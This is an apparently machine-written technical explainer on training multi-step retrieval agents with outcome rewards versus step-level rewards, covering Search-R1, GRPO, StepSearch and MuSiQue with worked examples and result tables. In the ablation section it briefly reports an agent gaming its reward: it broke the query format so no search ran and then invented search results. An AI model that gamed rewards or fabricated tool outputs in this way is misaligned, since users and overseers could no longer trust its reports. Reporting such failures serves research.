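# Process supervision and outcome reward for multi-step retrieval agents

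## How a retrieval agent is trained on its final answers

A retrieval agent is a language model that answers a question by running several searches. It reasons in text, writes a query, reads the passages that a search engine returns, and repeats these steps until it gives a final answer. A complete run, from the question to the final answer, is called a trajectory. Developers now often train these agents with reinforcement learning. The model produces trajectories, a reward function scores them, and an update to the model makes high-scoring trajectories more likely.

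An outcome reward scores only the final answer. Process supervision is any training signal attached to single steps, such as one query. If only one of an agent's four searches helped, the final score does not show which one. Working out how much each step contributed to the result is called credit assignment. Outcome rewards are easier to obtain than step signals because they need only questions with reference answers, and public datasets hold hundreds of thousands of those. Step signals require human annotation, a stronger model or a lot of extra computation, and researchers disagree about whether they improve agents enough to justify the extra resources.

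### The loop on one question

The usual baseline for outcome reward is Search-R1. To build it, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained open models from the Qwen2.5 family, mostly with 3 or 7 billion parameters, to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. One of their examples asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. This is a two-hop question because the agent has to identify the singer from one article before it can look up the birthplace in another.

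The model is prompted to reason first, then write either a query or an answer, each between its own pair of markers. On the fragrance question, the trained agent first wrote that it needed to identify the singer, then searched for information on the fragrance. When it wrote the closing marker, the surrounding software stopped the model, sent the query to a retriever (a neural ranker that finds passages close in meaning to the query), and pasted the results into the text. The first passage named Britney Spears. The agent then searched for Spears's birthplace, read that it was McComb, Mississippi, ran a third search for McComb's location, and answered correctly. A model trained with the same kind of reward but no search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and therefore answered Houston.

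The loop ends when the agent answers or has taken four actions. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the software adds a line telling it to rethink, which also counts as an action. Each search returns three passages. Jin and colleagues also tried one and five, and both did worse. They suspect that one passage misses too much, while five bring in so much irrelevant text that the model learns to ignore what it retrieves.

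### The reward, and what it leaves out

Search-R1's reward is exact match, or EM. It is 1 if the agent's answer is the same string as the reference answer, usually after small differences of case and punctuation have gone, and 0 otherwise. The common alternative is F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. If $P$ is the share of the agent's words that appear in the reference and $R$ the share of the reference's words that appear in the agent's answer, then

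$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An agent that answers "McComb" when the reference is "McComb, Mississippi" has $P = 1$ and $R = 1/2$, so its F1 is 0.67 while its EM is 0. The answer "Houston" scores 0 on both. Neither measure depends on anything the agent did before it answered.

Jin and colleagues kept the reward simple. They gave no bonus for correct formatting, because their models learned the format without one. They also used no learned reward model, because language models are sensitive to the form of such rewards in large training runs and the extra model requires more computation.

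A trajectory mixes text that the model wrote with passages that the retriever inserted. A standard update would adjust the probability of every token (word fragment) in the trajectory, which would partly train the model to reproduce Wikipedia text. Search-R1 masks the retrieved passages by leaving their tokens out of the training objective, though the model still reads them. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, masking raised average EM over seven benchmarks from 0.343 to 0.431. With the 3-billion-parameter one, the average rose from 0.262 to 0.303, although two of the seven scores fell slightly.

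### From a reward to an update

To determine which way to change the model, training algorithms use the reward to compute an advantage, which is how much better or worse a trajectory or step did than some baseline. They then make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, by an amount that scales with the size of the advantage.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the default in Search-R1, takes its baseline from a second network, the value model, which predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. PPO also clips the update, so that once a token's probability has moved about 20% from its value when the model produced the trajectory, moving it further brings no gain. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. With the settings Jin and colleagues chose, and ignoring the penalty, a token's advantage is the final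 reward minus the value model's prediction at that point. PPO can therefore give different steps of one trajectory different advantages. Suppose the predicted chance of success is 0.2 at the start and 0.6 once the passage about Spears has been retrieved, and the agent then fails. The first query gets an advantage of −0.2 and the text after the passage gets −0.6, so PPO discourages the good search less than the later text, which contains the mistake.

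This works only as well as the value model does. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced an alternative for training on mathematics, points out that the value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, and that a reward given only at the last token makes it hard to learn accurate predictions for every earlier token.

The alternative is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and most of the step-level methods for retrieval agents build on it. GRPO has no value model. For each question it samples a group of $G$ trajectories, called rollouts when they serve for training, and compares them with one another. If their rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

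$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

and every token in the rollout gets this same number. Training then maximises

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

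Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model sampled it, $\varepsilon$ sets the clipping range, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy. In Search-R1, the mask restricts the inner sum to the $n_i$ tokens that the agent wrote.

### Five rollouts

Search-R1 uses groups of five. Say that on the fragrance question one rollout answers correctly and four fail, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.447. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.8/0.447, about 1.79, and each failure gets −0.2/0.447, about −0.45. (Some implementations divide by $G$ instead of $G-1$ in the standard deviation. That gives 2 and −0.5, a difference of convention that *OR Else* (2026) mentions in its account of GRPO.)

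In one failed rollout, the agent searched for the fragrance, found the passage naming Spears, and then got the birthplace wrong. In another, it guessed Beyoncé without searching. Every token the agent wrote in both rollouts gets −0.45, so training makes the query that found the right passage less likely, just as it does the guess. The successful rollout has the opposite problem. If it resembles the trajectory that Jin and colleagues print, it contains a third search, for the location of McComb, although the second had already returned both the city and the state. They read this extra search as self-verification, which it may be, but it would earn +1.79 either way.

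Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, call the first effect gradient conflict, because training makes correct early steps less likely when a later step is wrong. This happens in single rollouts, but the term overstates the problem for training as a whole. If rollouts that open with the fragrance query end correctly 30% of the time and those with other openings 5%, the fragrance query appears more often among the successes, and its average advantage is positive over enough groups. The problem with outcome reward is mostly noise. The signal about any one step is right on average but very weak in a single sample, so the agent needs many rollouts to learn from it. Better credit assignment should therefore first make learning faster or more stable, and it need not lead to a higher final score if the outcome-trained agent gets enough rollouts.

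Averaging cannot help when every rollout in a group fails. All five rewards are 0, so each equals the mean and every advantage is 0 (given the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero). The group provides no outcome signal, even if three of the five rollouts found the first passage. The same happens when all five succeed, though less is lost. A common filter, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses for mathematics, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. This stops groups without a signal from diluting the batch, but it also removes the hardest questions.

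The chance that all five rollouts fail depends heavily on the number of hops. An agent that gets each hop right 60% of the time, independently, answers a two-hop question correctly with probability 0.36 and a four-hop question with probability 0.13. All five rollouts then fail on about 11% of two-hop questions and about half of four-hop questions. Larger groups would fix this. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, and at that size almost no group would fail entirely. For a retrieval agent, however, each extra rollout also means extra searches.

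### The benchmarks

Nearly all work on these agents uses the same few question sets. The sets differ in what they include besides the answer, which determines the kinds of step signal available.

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers write roughly 113,000 questions while looking at pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, and mark the sentences they relied on. Many of the questions require identifying a bridge entity, such as Spears in the fragrance question. Others compare two things, for instance whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. An agent that guesses on a yes-or-no comparison earns the reward half the time, though only 6% of questions in a sample of 100 had yes-or-no answers.

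2WikiMultihopQA is larger and built more mechanically. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) describes generating its questions from templates, logical rules and the structured database Wikidata, and attaching a reasoning path to each. *ConRAG* (2026) gives its size as 192,606 questions. Some of the rules hide the intermediate step. For example, two "father" relations become "paternal grandfather", so the wording no longer indicates that there is someone in between.

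In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built multi-hop questions by taking single-hop questions from existing datasets and joining two whenever the answer to one appeared in the other. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" They built chains and branching structures of up to four hops in the same way, for about 25,000 questions in all. Every question therefore comes with a decomposition into sub-questions, with an answer and a supporting paragraph for each. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) counts 19,938 answerable questions in the training portion, and their decompositions can be used as step-level annotation without commissioning new work.

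Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue because many supposedly multi-hop questions have shortcuts. One HotpotQA question is, in effect, "Which famous satirical novel was written by the person who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*?" The accompanying paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a reader can skip the first hop. For MuSiQue, they trained a strong question-answering model and discarded combinations of sub-questions in which the model could answer a later one with the earlier answer blanked out. The passages that such datasets mark as necessary are called gold evidence, though the HotpotQA example suggests they may not all be necessary.

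Bamboogle is a test set of 125 two-hop questions, so each question is worth 0.8 points. The usual single-hop sets are Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, where one good search is normally enough.

### How far the bare recipe goes

Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested it on all seven sets. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter base model, it reached an average EM of 0.431, compared with 0.304 for retrieving once with the original question and then answering, and 0.276 for reinforcement learning without search. During training the agent learned to search more often, although the reward included no term for searching. Its responses got shorter over the first hundred steps as it dropped filler, then longer as it searched more.

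The agent is weak where we would expect from the argument about credit. On MuSiQue it scored 0.196, far above the 0.058 of single retrieval but less than half its own score on HotpotQA. The 3-billion-parameter base model, after outcome training, beat single retrieval by 0.406 to 0.348 on Natural Questions, but only by 0.049 to 0.047 on MuSiQue and 0.088 to 0.080 on Bamboogle. It seems to have learned to search but not to chain searches. The instruction-tuned version, which follows the prompt better from the start, reached 0.103 on MuSiQue and 0.264 on Bamboogle. Outcome reward can only reinforce behaviour that already appears in the rollouts, and a small base model may produce too few successful two-search runs to learn from.

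The results do not clearly favor PPO or GRPO. GRPO learned faster in every setting, but its reward collapsed when training went on for long. Its final scores were slightly higher than PPO's for three of the four starting models and much lower for the fourth, the 7-billion-parameter base model (0.350 against 0.431). For that model, Jin and colleagues also varied GRPO's group size. Groups of five scored 0.350, groups of three 0.363, and groups of one 0.410. With a single rollout there is nothing to compare, so the method reduces to REINFORCE, an older algorithm that weights a rollout by its reward. Under a 0-or-1 reward, failed rollouts then have weight zero, so training does not make the good searches inside them less likely. This may explain the better score, but the smaller groups also trained more stably, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

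Training on final answers is a respectable baseline for step-level methods. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) retrained this baseline under the same conditions as three step-level methods, and it came first in most settings.

### What mathematics suggested

The idea that feedback on steps should work better than feedback on answers comes largely from mathematics. The first comparison, by Uesato and colleagues in 2022, found that the two gave similar final performance on grade-school problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues then used harder problems and far more human feedback in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People working for OpenAI labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and the team used the labels to train a process reward model, a separate model that scores single steps. They trained a second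 reward model only on whether final answers were right. Each model then picked the best of many candidate solutions to each problem. The process reward model did clearly better, picking a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems in a test sample, and its lead grew with the number of candidates.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the team ran a smaller experiment that varied only the type of supervision, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step supervision again did better, partly because checking only the final answer counts solutions as good even when they reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

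Lightman and colleagues compared ways of judging finished solutions and deliberately left the model that wrote them unchanged, so their result does not settle how to train a model, though people often cite it as if it did. Evidence about training came soon after and showed a smaller effect. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards either at the end of a solution or after each step. On the grade-school set GSM8K, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 81.8% with the final reward and to 84.1% with step rewards. On the harder MATH set, it rose from 28.6% to 31.3% and 33.0%, respectively. *DeepSeekMath* reports the same kind of gain for GRPO. In its step-level version, each step's score is normalised across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward, so early steps can have different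 advantages from later ones.

### Why a search is harder to grade than a line of algebra

Whether a search was good depends on things the agent cannot see, whereas a line in a proof is right or wrong given the lines above it. A sensible query may return nothing useful because the passage is missing from the collection, or because the retriever ranked it fourth and the agent sees only the top three results. A vague query may find the right passage by luck. A grader therefore has to choose between judging a query by whether it was sensible given what the agent knew and judging it by what it returned, and the two judgments often differ.

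The final answer is also a looser check on the agent's steps than it is in mathematics. The model may have learned where Britney Spears was born during pretraining. It can then answer correctly after a series of useless searches, and the outcome reward reinforces all of them. Zhao and colleagues found many such cases among questions whose gold evidence was not in the collection. Several routes may also lead to the same fact. Finding the birthplace in an article about McComb is valid, though the annotation may list only the article about Spears.

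### Where step credit can come from

Human experts could grade each search, but Zhang and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive, and the systems in use rely on four other sources.

The method of judging individual searches that takes the fewest resources is to use annotations a dataset already has. If the dataset lists the gold evidence or the sub-questions, a program can check after each search whether the agent has retrieved something new that it needed. This requires no additional model and very little computation, but it works only for questions with these annotations, most of which were built by combining simpler questions or facts.

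Where the records do not exist, an external teacher, usually a stronger model, can supply them. It can write sub-questions, label steps as good or bad, or run the searches itself so that the agent can learn from its trajectories. Using a teacher costs money, and the teacher makes errors. A team training the strongest model available also has no stronger model to use as a teacher.

A trained judge is a process reward model for searches. It can score any step of any trajectory, including on questions without annotations. But its training labels have to come from one of the other sources, so it extends that source more than it replaces it.

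The last option is to score steps using the agent's own runs. One can branch a trajectory at some point and see which branch does better, match similar situations across separate rollouts, or measure whether a search raised the probability the model assigns to the reference answer. These methods need no teacher and no annotation beyond the reference answer, but they still depend on that answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says of automatic step labels in general that they enrich a target without changing where it comes from. Methods of this kind spread the outcome reward over the steps without adding knowledge about which evidence a question needs.

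### The Monte Carlo estimate

One technique recurs under several of these headings. To find out how good a position is, let the model continue from it several times and count how often it ends up right. Wang and colleagues introduced it for labelling mathematics solutions without human help. If $N$ continuations from a step $s_t$ end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and $a^*$ is the reference answer, the estimated value of the position is

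$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*].$$

They also defined a cruder version that marks a step as good if any continuation succeeds, and used it in training because yes-or-no labels fit a standard language-model setup. This rule is generous. With the eight continuations they used, a position from which the model succeeds one time in ten gets the label "good" 57% of the time.

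On the fragrance question, suppose one of five continuations from the bare question succeeds, and three of five succeed once the passage about Spears has been retrieved. The values are 0.2 and 0.6, so the first search gets credit for the difference, +0.4, whatever happened afterwards in the original rollout. The outcome reward could not provide this separate credit for the search. However, with five continuations at each point, the difference has a standard error of about 0.28, so a gap of 0.4 could easily be chance. Halving that error takes four times as many continuations, each with its own searches, at every step of every trajectory. For this reason, such estimates are often computed once to build a fixed set of labels. *ReARTeR* (2025), for example, labels a step good when more than half of its continuations succeed, and uses these labels to train a judge for retrieval-augmented reasoning.

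Sampling more continuations does not fix the estimate's other weakness. *SCAN* (2025) shows for mathematics that the estimate measures how likely the completing model is to reach the answer from a given step, not whether the step is correct. The two differ when a weak model fails after a correct step or a strong one recovers from a wrong one. Memorized facts make this worse for a retrieval agent. If the model has memorized that Spears was born in McComb, nearly every continuation succeeds once the agent has the name, so a search that finds the birthplace gets the same near-zero credit as one that finds nothing.

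## StepSearch and rewards from sub-questions written by GPT-4o

MuSiQue records a decomposition for every question, so it is an obvious dataset on which to try rewarding single searches. Zheng, An and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, kept the search loop of Search-R1, built on its code, and added rewards for the queries an agent writes and the passages it retrieves. They reported improvements over outcome-trained agents of 11.2 points for 3-billion-parameter models and 4.2 points for 7-billion-parameter ones, using 19,000 training questions where Search-R1 had used 170,000. However, StepSearch and Search-R1 differ in more than their step rewards, and most of the 7-billion-parameter gain depends on which baseline one picks. (EM scores from here on are percentages, so Search-R1's average of 0.431 would be 43.1.)

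### From decompositions to search queries

MuSiQue's decompositions do not include search queries, so Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn each decomposition into a coherent series of sub-questions with answers, and then to write several search queries for each sub-question. They sent every query to several sources, such as Google, Bing and the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and kept it if at least half of the sources returned valid results. They do not say exactly what counts as valid, so the filter may show only that a query works as a search, not that it finds the answer to its sub-question. About 60,000 queries passed, roughly three per question and one or two per sub-question.

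The choice of GPT-4o seems to matter little. When Zheng and colleagues had the open model Qwen2.5-72B write the queries instead, the top three passages contained 72.8% of the target documents, compared with 73.0% for GPT-4o's queries. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages, raised both figures to about 86.5%. They conclude that the retriever is the bottleneck and that knowledge from the external model contributes little. But Qwen2.5-72B is ten times the size of the largest model they trained, so the test shows that one large model can replace another at writing queries, not whether the agent can do without one.

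### The search-key reward

StepSearch's answer reward is F1, and it falls to zero if the agent breaks the required format, for instance by answering without having searched. The queries from GPT-4o enter through a second term, the search-key reward, which measures how closely the agent's queries match the reference queries. If a question has $M$ sub-questions, $k_{ij}$ is the $j$-th reference query for sub-question $i$, and $q_1, \dots, q_T$ are the agent's own queries, then

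$$r_{\text{key}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_{j}\,\max_{t}\,F_1(q_t, k_{ij}).$$

Each sub-question's score is the highest word overlap between any of the agent's queries and any reference query for that sub-question. The reward is the average of these scores.

One MuSiQue question asks for the county and state of the city where the radio station KBQI is located. The trained agent searched for "where is KBQI located", read that the station is in Albuquerque, and then searched for "Albuquerque county and state". If the only reference query for the first sub-question had been "KBQI radio station location", the agent's first query would have had an F1 of 0.25, because the two queries have four words each and share one, even though the agent's query found the right passage. With "where is KBQI" as the reference, the same query would have scored 0.86. Using several reference queries per sub-question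 makes it less likely that a good query scores low, but the reward still depends on wording.

StepSearch multiplies the search-key reward by a weight, adds it to the answer reward, and gives PPO the sum at the last token of the trajectory. The search-key reward is therefore not assigned to the particular search that earned it. An agent that issues one good query and five useless ones gets the same search-key reward as an agent that issues only the good one.

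### Evidence gain and the redundancy penalty

The reward for each search depends on what that search returned. The positive part is the gold evidence that the search adds to what the agent had already retrieved. Zheng and colleagues call this information gain, but "evidence gain" is clearer here because later papers use their term for a change in the model's confidence in the answer.

To measure it, they represent each document by its TF-IDF weights, which count how often a word occurs in the document and give more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. The cosine similarity of two such representations is 1 for identical documents and 0 for documents with no words in common. Let $g_1, \dots, g_n$ be the gold documents for a question and $d_1^t, \dots, d_k^t$ the passages that search $t$ returned. For each gold document, the program finds the closest passage, compares that similarity with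 the best one from earlier searches, and counts only the improvement:

$$c_i^t = \max_{j}\cos(g_i, d_j^t), \qquad G^t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(c_i^t - m_i^{t-1},\,0\big), \qquad m_i^t = \max\big(m_i^{t-1}, c_i^t\big).$$

Here $m_i^t$ is the best similarity to gold document $i$ so far, starting from 0. The order in which the agent finds the documents does not matter, because the formula does not include dependencies between sub-questions.

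The redundancy penalty $P^t$ is the share of the $k$ passages that an earlier search had returned, and the reward for the search is $r^t = G^t - P^t$. Zheng and colleagues added the penalty because agents early in training kept searching for things they had already found. One such agent had to name the institution that publishes a quarterly named after the state containing the Eastwood Park Historic District. Its first search found the district, in Minot, North Dakota. Its second search, for the district's location, returned two of the same three articles, for which the penalty would be 0.67. Its third returned one of them again, for which the penalty would be 0.33. The agent then correctly answered "University of North Dakota", although, judging by their titles, none of the retrieved articles was about the quarterly. Because the answer was correct, an outcome reward would have reinforced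 both repeated searches.

PPO receives $r^t$ at the last token of each search round. The reward reaches the earlier query tokens through the advantage, which takes into account all rewards after a given token.

### An example with two gold documents

Suppose a question has two gold documents, and the passages from the first search have best similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 to them. The agent has more or less found the first document, while the passages share a few words with the second. The evidence gain is $(0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45$. The second search has best similarities of 0.3 and 0.7. It adds nothing on the first document, because 0.3 is below the 0.8 already reached, and it adds $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$ on the second, so the gain is $(0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.30$.

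If one of the three passages in the second search is a repeat, the penalty is 0.33 and the net reward is about −0.03, even though the search found the missing evidence. A search that returned three new but irrelevant passages would have received about 0.

If the agent misreads the passages and answers wrongly, the total reward after each query is 0 under an outcome reward. With the step rewards, and leaving out discounting and the search-key reward, the total is $0.45 - 0.03 = 0.42$ after the first query and −0.03 after the second. PPO subtracts the value model's prediction from each total. The first query now gets credit in a failed trajectory, as it should, but the second still does not. If the agent answers correctly, the answer reward of 1 far outweighs the −0.03. So the penalty can cancel the credit for a useful search when the answer is wrong, which is when a separate reward for the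 search matters most.

This follows from the scale of the two terms. The gains over a whole trajectory add up to the average of the final similarities, which is at most 1, while every search after the first can incur a penalty of up to 1. The imbalance grows with the number of hops, because finding one of $n$ gold documents adds at most $1/n$, but repeating one of three retrieved passages always subtracts 1/3. On a four-hop question, a search that finds a gold document exactly and repeats one passage gets $0.25 - 0.33 = -0.08$.

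### What comes from GPT-4o and what comes from the dataset

Zheng and colleagues store the reference queries and the gold documents in separate fields of their code's data format, and they use each for a different reward.

| Reward | What it requires | Where PPO receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | Reference answer | End of the trajectory |
| Search-key reward | Queries written by GPT-4o | End of the trajectory |
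| Evidence gain | MuSiQue's gold documents | End of each search round |
| Redundancy penalty | The agent's own search history | End of each search round |

Both rewards for single searches therefore work without GPT-4o. Researchers describing StepSearch sometimes miss this. Zhao and colleagues, for example, write that StepSearch approximates the gain with documents retrieved by a stronger model's sub-queries, but Zheng and colleagues define the gain over the ground-truth documents.

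The gold documents also have to be in the collection the agent searches. During training, StepSearch's agents searched a small document base built from MuSiQue, about 0.35% of the size of the Wikipedia collection, which avoids the problem of gold documents missing from Wikipedia. Samarinas, Chang and Zamani (2026), in *Truncated Step-Level Sampling with Process Rewards for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, object both to this need for gold documents and to TF-IDF as a measure of usefulness. Their objection to TF-IDF is fair, because a passage that gives the needed fact in other words gets little credit, and an irrelevant passage that shares names with the gold document gets some.

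### The comparison with plain PPO

To measure the effect of the added rewards, Zheng and colleagues trained the same base models with ordinary PPO and GRPO, using only answer F1 as the reward. They tested all the models on the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The last column is the unweighted mean of the four EM scores.

| Model and method | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
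| 7B, StepSearch | 38.0 | 38.5 | 21.6 | 46.7 | 36.2 |
| 7B, PPO | 37.4 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 43.2 | 32.2 |
| 7B, GRPO | 35.1 | 26.6 | 20.2 | 40.0 | 30.5 |
| 3B, StepSearch | 32.9 | 33.9 | 18.1 | 32.8 | 29.4 |
| 3B, PPO | 22.3 | 22.5 | 9.0 | 17.6 | 17.9 |
| 3B, GRPO | 25.6 | 25.6 | 11.4 | 22.4 | 21.3 |

The 3-billion-parameter model improves greatly on every dataset, and its score on MuSiQue doubles. This fits the earlier observation that with outcome rewards, small base models learn to search but not to chain searches. If few trajectories succeed, a reward for finding the first document gives the model something to learn from.

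For the 7-billion-parameter model, nearly two thirds of the total gain comes from 2WikiMultihopQA. The other three sets improve by 0.6, 1.8 and 3.5 points, and the 3.5-point gain, on Bamboogle, amounts to four or five questions. The 2WikiMultihopQA score may also reflect more than search ability. Zheng and colleagues count 31% of its answers as yes or no, so a model that handles comparison questions badly loses many points there however well it searches.

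This comparison may not isolate the effect of the step rewards. Zheng and colleagues state the reward for the PPO and GRPO controls and the collection used in testing, but not the questions or documents that the controls trained on. They plot F1 for both StepSearch and PPO on "the training set" and list plain PPO as the starting point of their ablations, so the controls probably used the same MuSiQue questions and small document base as StepSearch. If so, this is the fairest comparison in the paper, although its scores are given without a spread over repeated runs.

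### Which of the rewards matter

Zheng and colleagues also removed rewards one at a time from the 7-billion-parameter model, and added them one at a time to plain PPO for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Rewards | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, all | 38.0 | 38.5 | 21.6 | 46.7 | 36.2 |
| 7B, no search-key reward | 40.4 | 38.8 | 20.4 | 43.2 | 35.7 |
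| 7B, no evidence gain | 36.5 | 36.5 | 20.8 | 42.1 | 34.0 |
| 7B, no redundancy penalty | 37.7 | 30.0 | 19.0 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| 7B, neither gain nor penalty | 36.1 | 36.0 | 19.2 | 38.4 | 32.4 |
| 3B, answer and search-key reward | 25.9 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 23.2 | 19.9 |
| 3B, answer and penalty | 25.8 | 22.7 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 19.0 |
| 3B, answer and evidence gain | 32.3 | 35.5 | 16.9 | 34.4 | 29.8 |
| 3B, answer, gain and penalty | 32.8 | 32.6 | 18.5 | 36.0 | 30.0 |
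| 3B, answer and sub-answers | 33.9 | 29.3 | 17.6 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

The queries from GPT-4o contribute very little to the final scores. Without the search-key reward, the 7-billion-parameter model does better on HotpotQA and slightly better on 2Wiki, and its mean falls by only half a point. Adding the search-key reward to plain PPO, with no rewards for individual searches, raises the 7-billion-parameter model's mean from 32.2 to 32.4. The same change adds two points for the 3-billion-parameter model, but training that model with only evidence gain and the penalty works as well as training it with all the rewards.

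Zheng and colleagues credit the search-key reward with faster learning, but they found that training tended to collapse when that reward was the only addition to the answer reward. In their example, the agent was asked for the birth date of the leader who wanted to unify Germany. It wrote a query with a faulty closing marker, so no search took place, and then made up the search results. They attribute this to the model learning to exploit the format rules. It is unclear how this would earn more reward, since the search-key reward is supposed to count only well-formed queries.

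Evidence gain accounts for almost all of the improvement in the 3-billion-parameter model, from 17.9 to 29.8. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model are harder to interpret. Evidence gain without the penalty does slightly worse than no step reward (31.5 against 32.4), the penalty without evidence gain does better (34.0), and the two together do best. Perhaps the larger model already finds the evidence and improves mostly by repeating itself less. But each version was run only once, and scores on 2Wiki range from 28.2 to 38.8 across these versions, so some of the pattern could be chance.

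In the sub-answer experiment, the agent had to write out its sub-questions and answer each one along the way. The reward at the end of the trajectory included a score for those sub-answers, and single searches earned no reward. For example, on a question about the prime minister of the country whose invasion of a footballer's homeland led to US military action, the agent wrote "Kuwait", then "Iraq", then the name. With this training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 28.0, close to the result with evidence gain. The prompt was different too, which may have helped, but the result suggests that checking whether the agent found the intermediate facts matters more than rewarding each search as it happens.

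### Better retrieval and smaller gains in answers

The rewards changed how the agents search. On MuSiQue's development questions and document base, the 7-billion-parameter StepSearch agent issued 5,870 queries and Search-R1 issued 7,585. Zheng and colleagues counted 68% of StepSearch's queries as effective and 45% of Search-R1's. StepSearch retrieved 85.5% of the target documents, and Search-R1 retrieved 81.4%. The test conditions favour StepSearch, which trained on that document base with a reward for finding such documents.

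The evidence gain does not measure whether the agent uses the documents it retrieves. In one example, the agent had to name the father of Empress Wang's husband. Its first search returned passages about three women with that name or title, including the right empress, and one passage named her husband's father. The agent followed the top passage, which was about a different Empress Wang, and answered wrongly. Zheng and colleagues say that StepSearch relies too much on the first passage in the search results, and they list less self-reflective reasoning among its limitations.

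Step rewards can also help when the reference answer is poor. When asked where Amílcar Cabral International Airport is, the agent found the right article and answered "Sal Island", but it scored 0 because the reference answer is "Atlantic Ocean". A reward for retrieving the right document would still have credited the search.

### The claim to beat Search-R1

Zheng and colleagues list improvements of 5.7, 9.1, 10.0 and 15.2 points over standard baselines. These figures compare StepSearch with Search-R1 on the four test sets when both start from the 3-billion-parameter base model, the comparison most favourable to StepSearch. When both start from the instruction-tuned version, the mean difference falls from 10.0 points to 5.7.

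With the 7-billion-parameter base model, StepSearch averages 36.2 and Search-R1 averages 35.5. Search-R1 scores higher on HotpotQA (43.2 to 38.0) but lower on the other three sets. StepSearch's small average lead depends on how one runs Search-R1. Zheng and colleagues measured Search-R1 at 35.0 on 2Wiki, whereas Samarinas and colleagues list it at 38.2. Search-R1 averages 36.1 on the scores Samarinas and colleagues list for the four sets, almost the same as StepSearch. The claimed 4.2-point gain for 7-billion-parameter models is closest to the 4.1-point difference between StepSearch and the plain PPO control.

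The two agents also trained under different conditions. Search-R1 trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and StepSearch on MuSiQue, so each had trained on data from one of the four test benchmarks. StepSearch searched a small document collection during training, which made the gold documents easier to find. It used fewer training questions, but probably not less computation, because 500 training steps with batches of 256 would have taken it through its questions six or seven times.

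StepSearch and Search-R1 also use different answer rewards, F1 and EM respectively. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, tested this difference by training a 0.8-billion-parameter model on MuSiQue with three outcome rewards and three random seeds for each. At equal training length, the EM reward did worst with every seed, even when they scored the agents by EM. They cite a similar result at 7 billion parameters, but also a study of larger models in which F1 did worse because the agents stopped giving answers. Some of StepSearch's lead over Search-R1 could therefore come from F1 alone. The comparison with the plain PPO control avoids this problem because both used F1.

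ReSearch, an agent trained with an outcome reward, is a closer match to StepSearch than Search-R1 is. Like StepSearch, it was trained on MuSiQue with an F1 reward, though it used GRPO and a small reward for correct format. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of the 7-billion-parameter models, StepSearch scored 9.3 points higher than ReSearch when training started from the base model, but only 1.4 points higher when it started from the instruction-tuned model.

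Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote in the May 2025 preprint of *StepSearch* that they did not know how StepSearch would perform with as much training data as Search-R1. The November 2025 EMNLP version drops this statement but contains no experiment that answers the question. It also has corrected or repeated results for ZeroSearch, an outcome-trained agent that learns from simulated search results. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter ZeroSearch averaged 25.5 in the preprint and averages 35.0 in the EMNLP version, half a point more than the matching StepSearch model. The claim of 11.2 and 4.2 points is the same in both versions.

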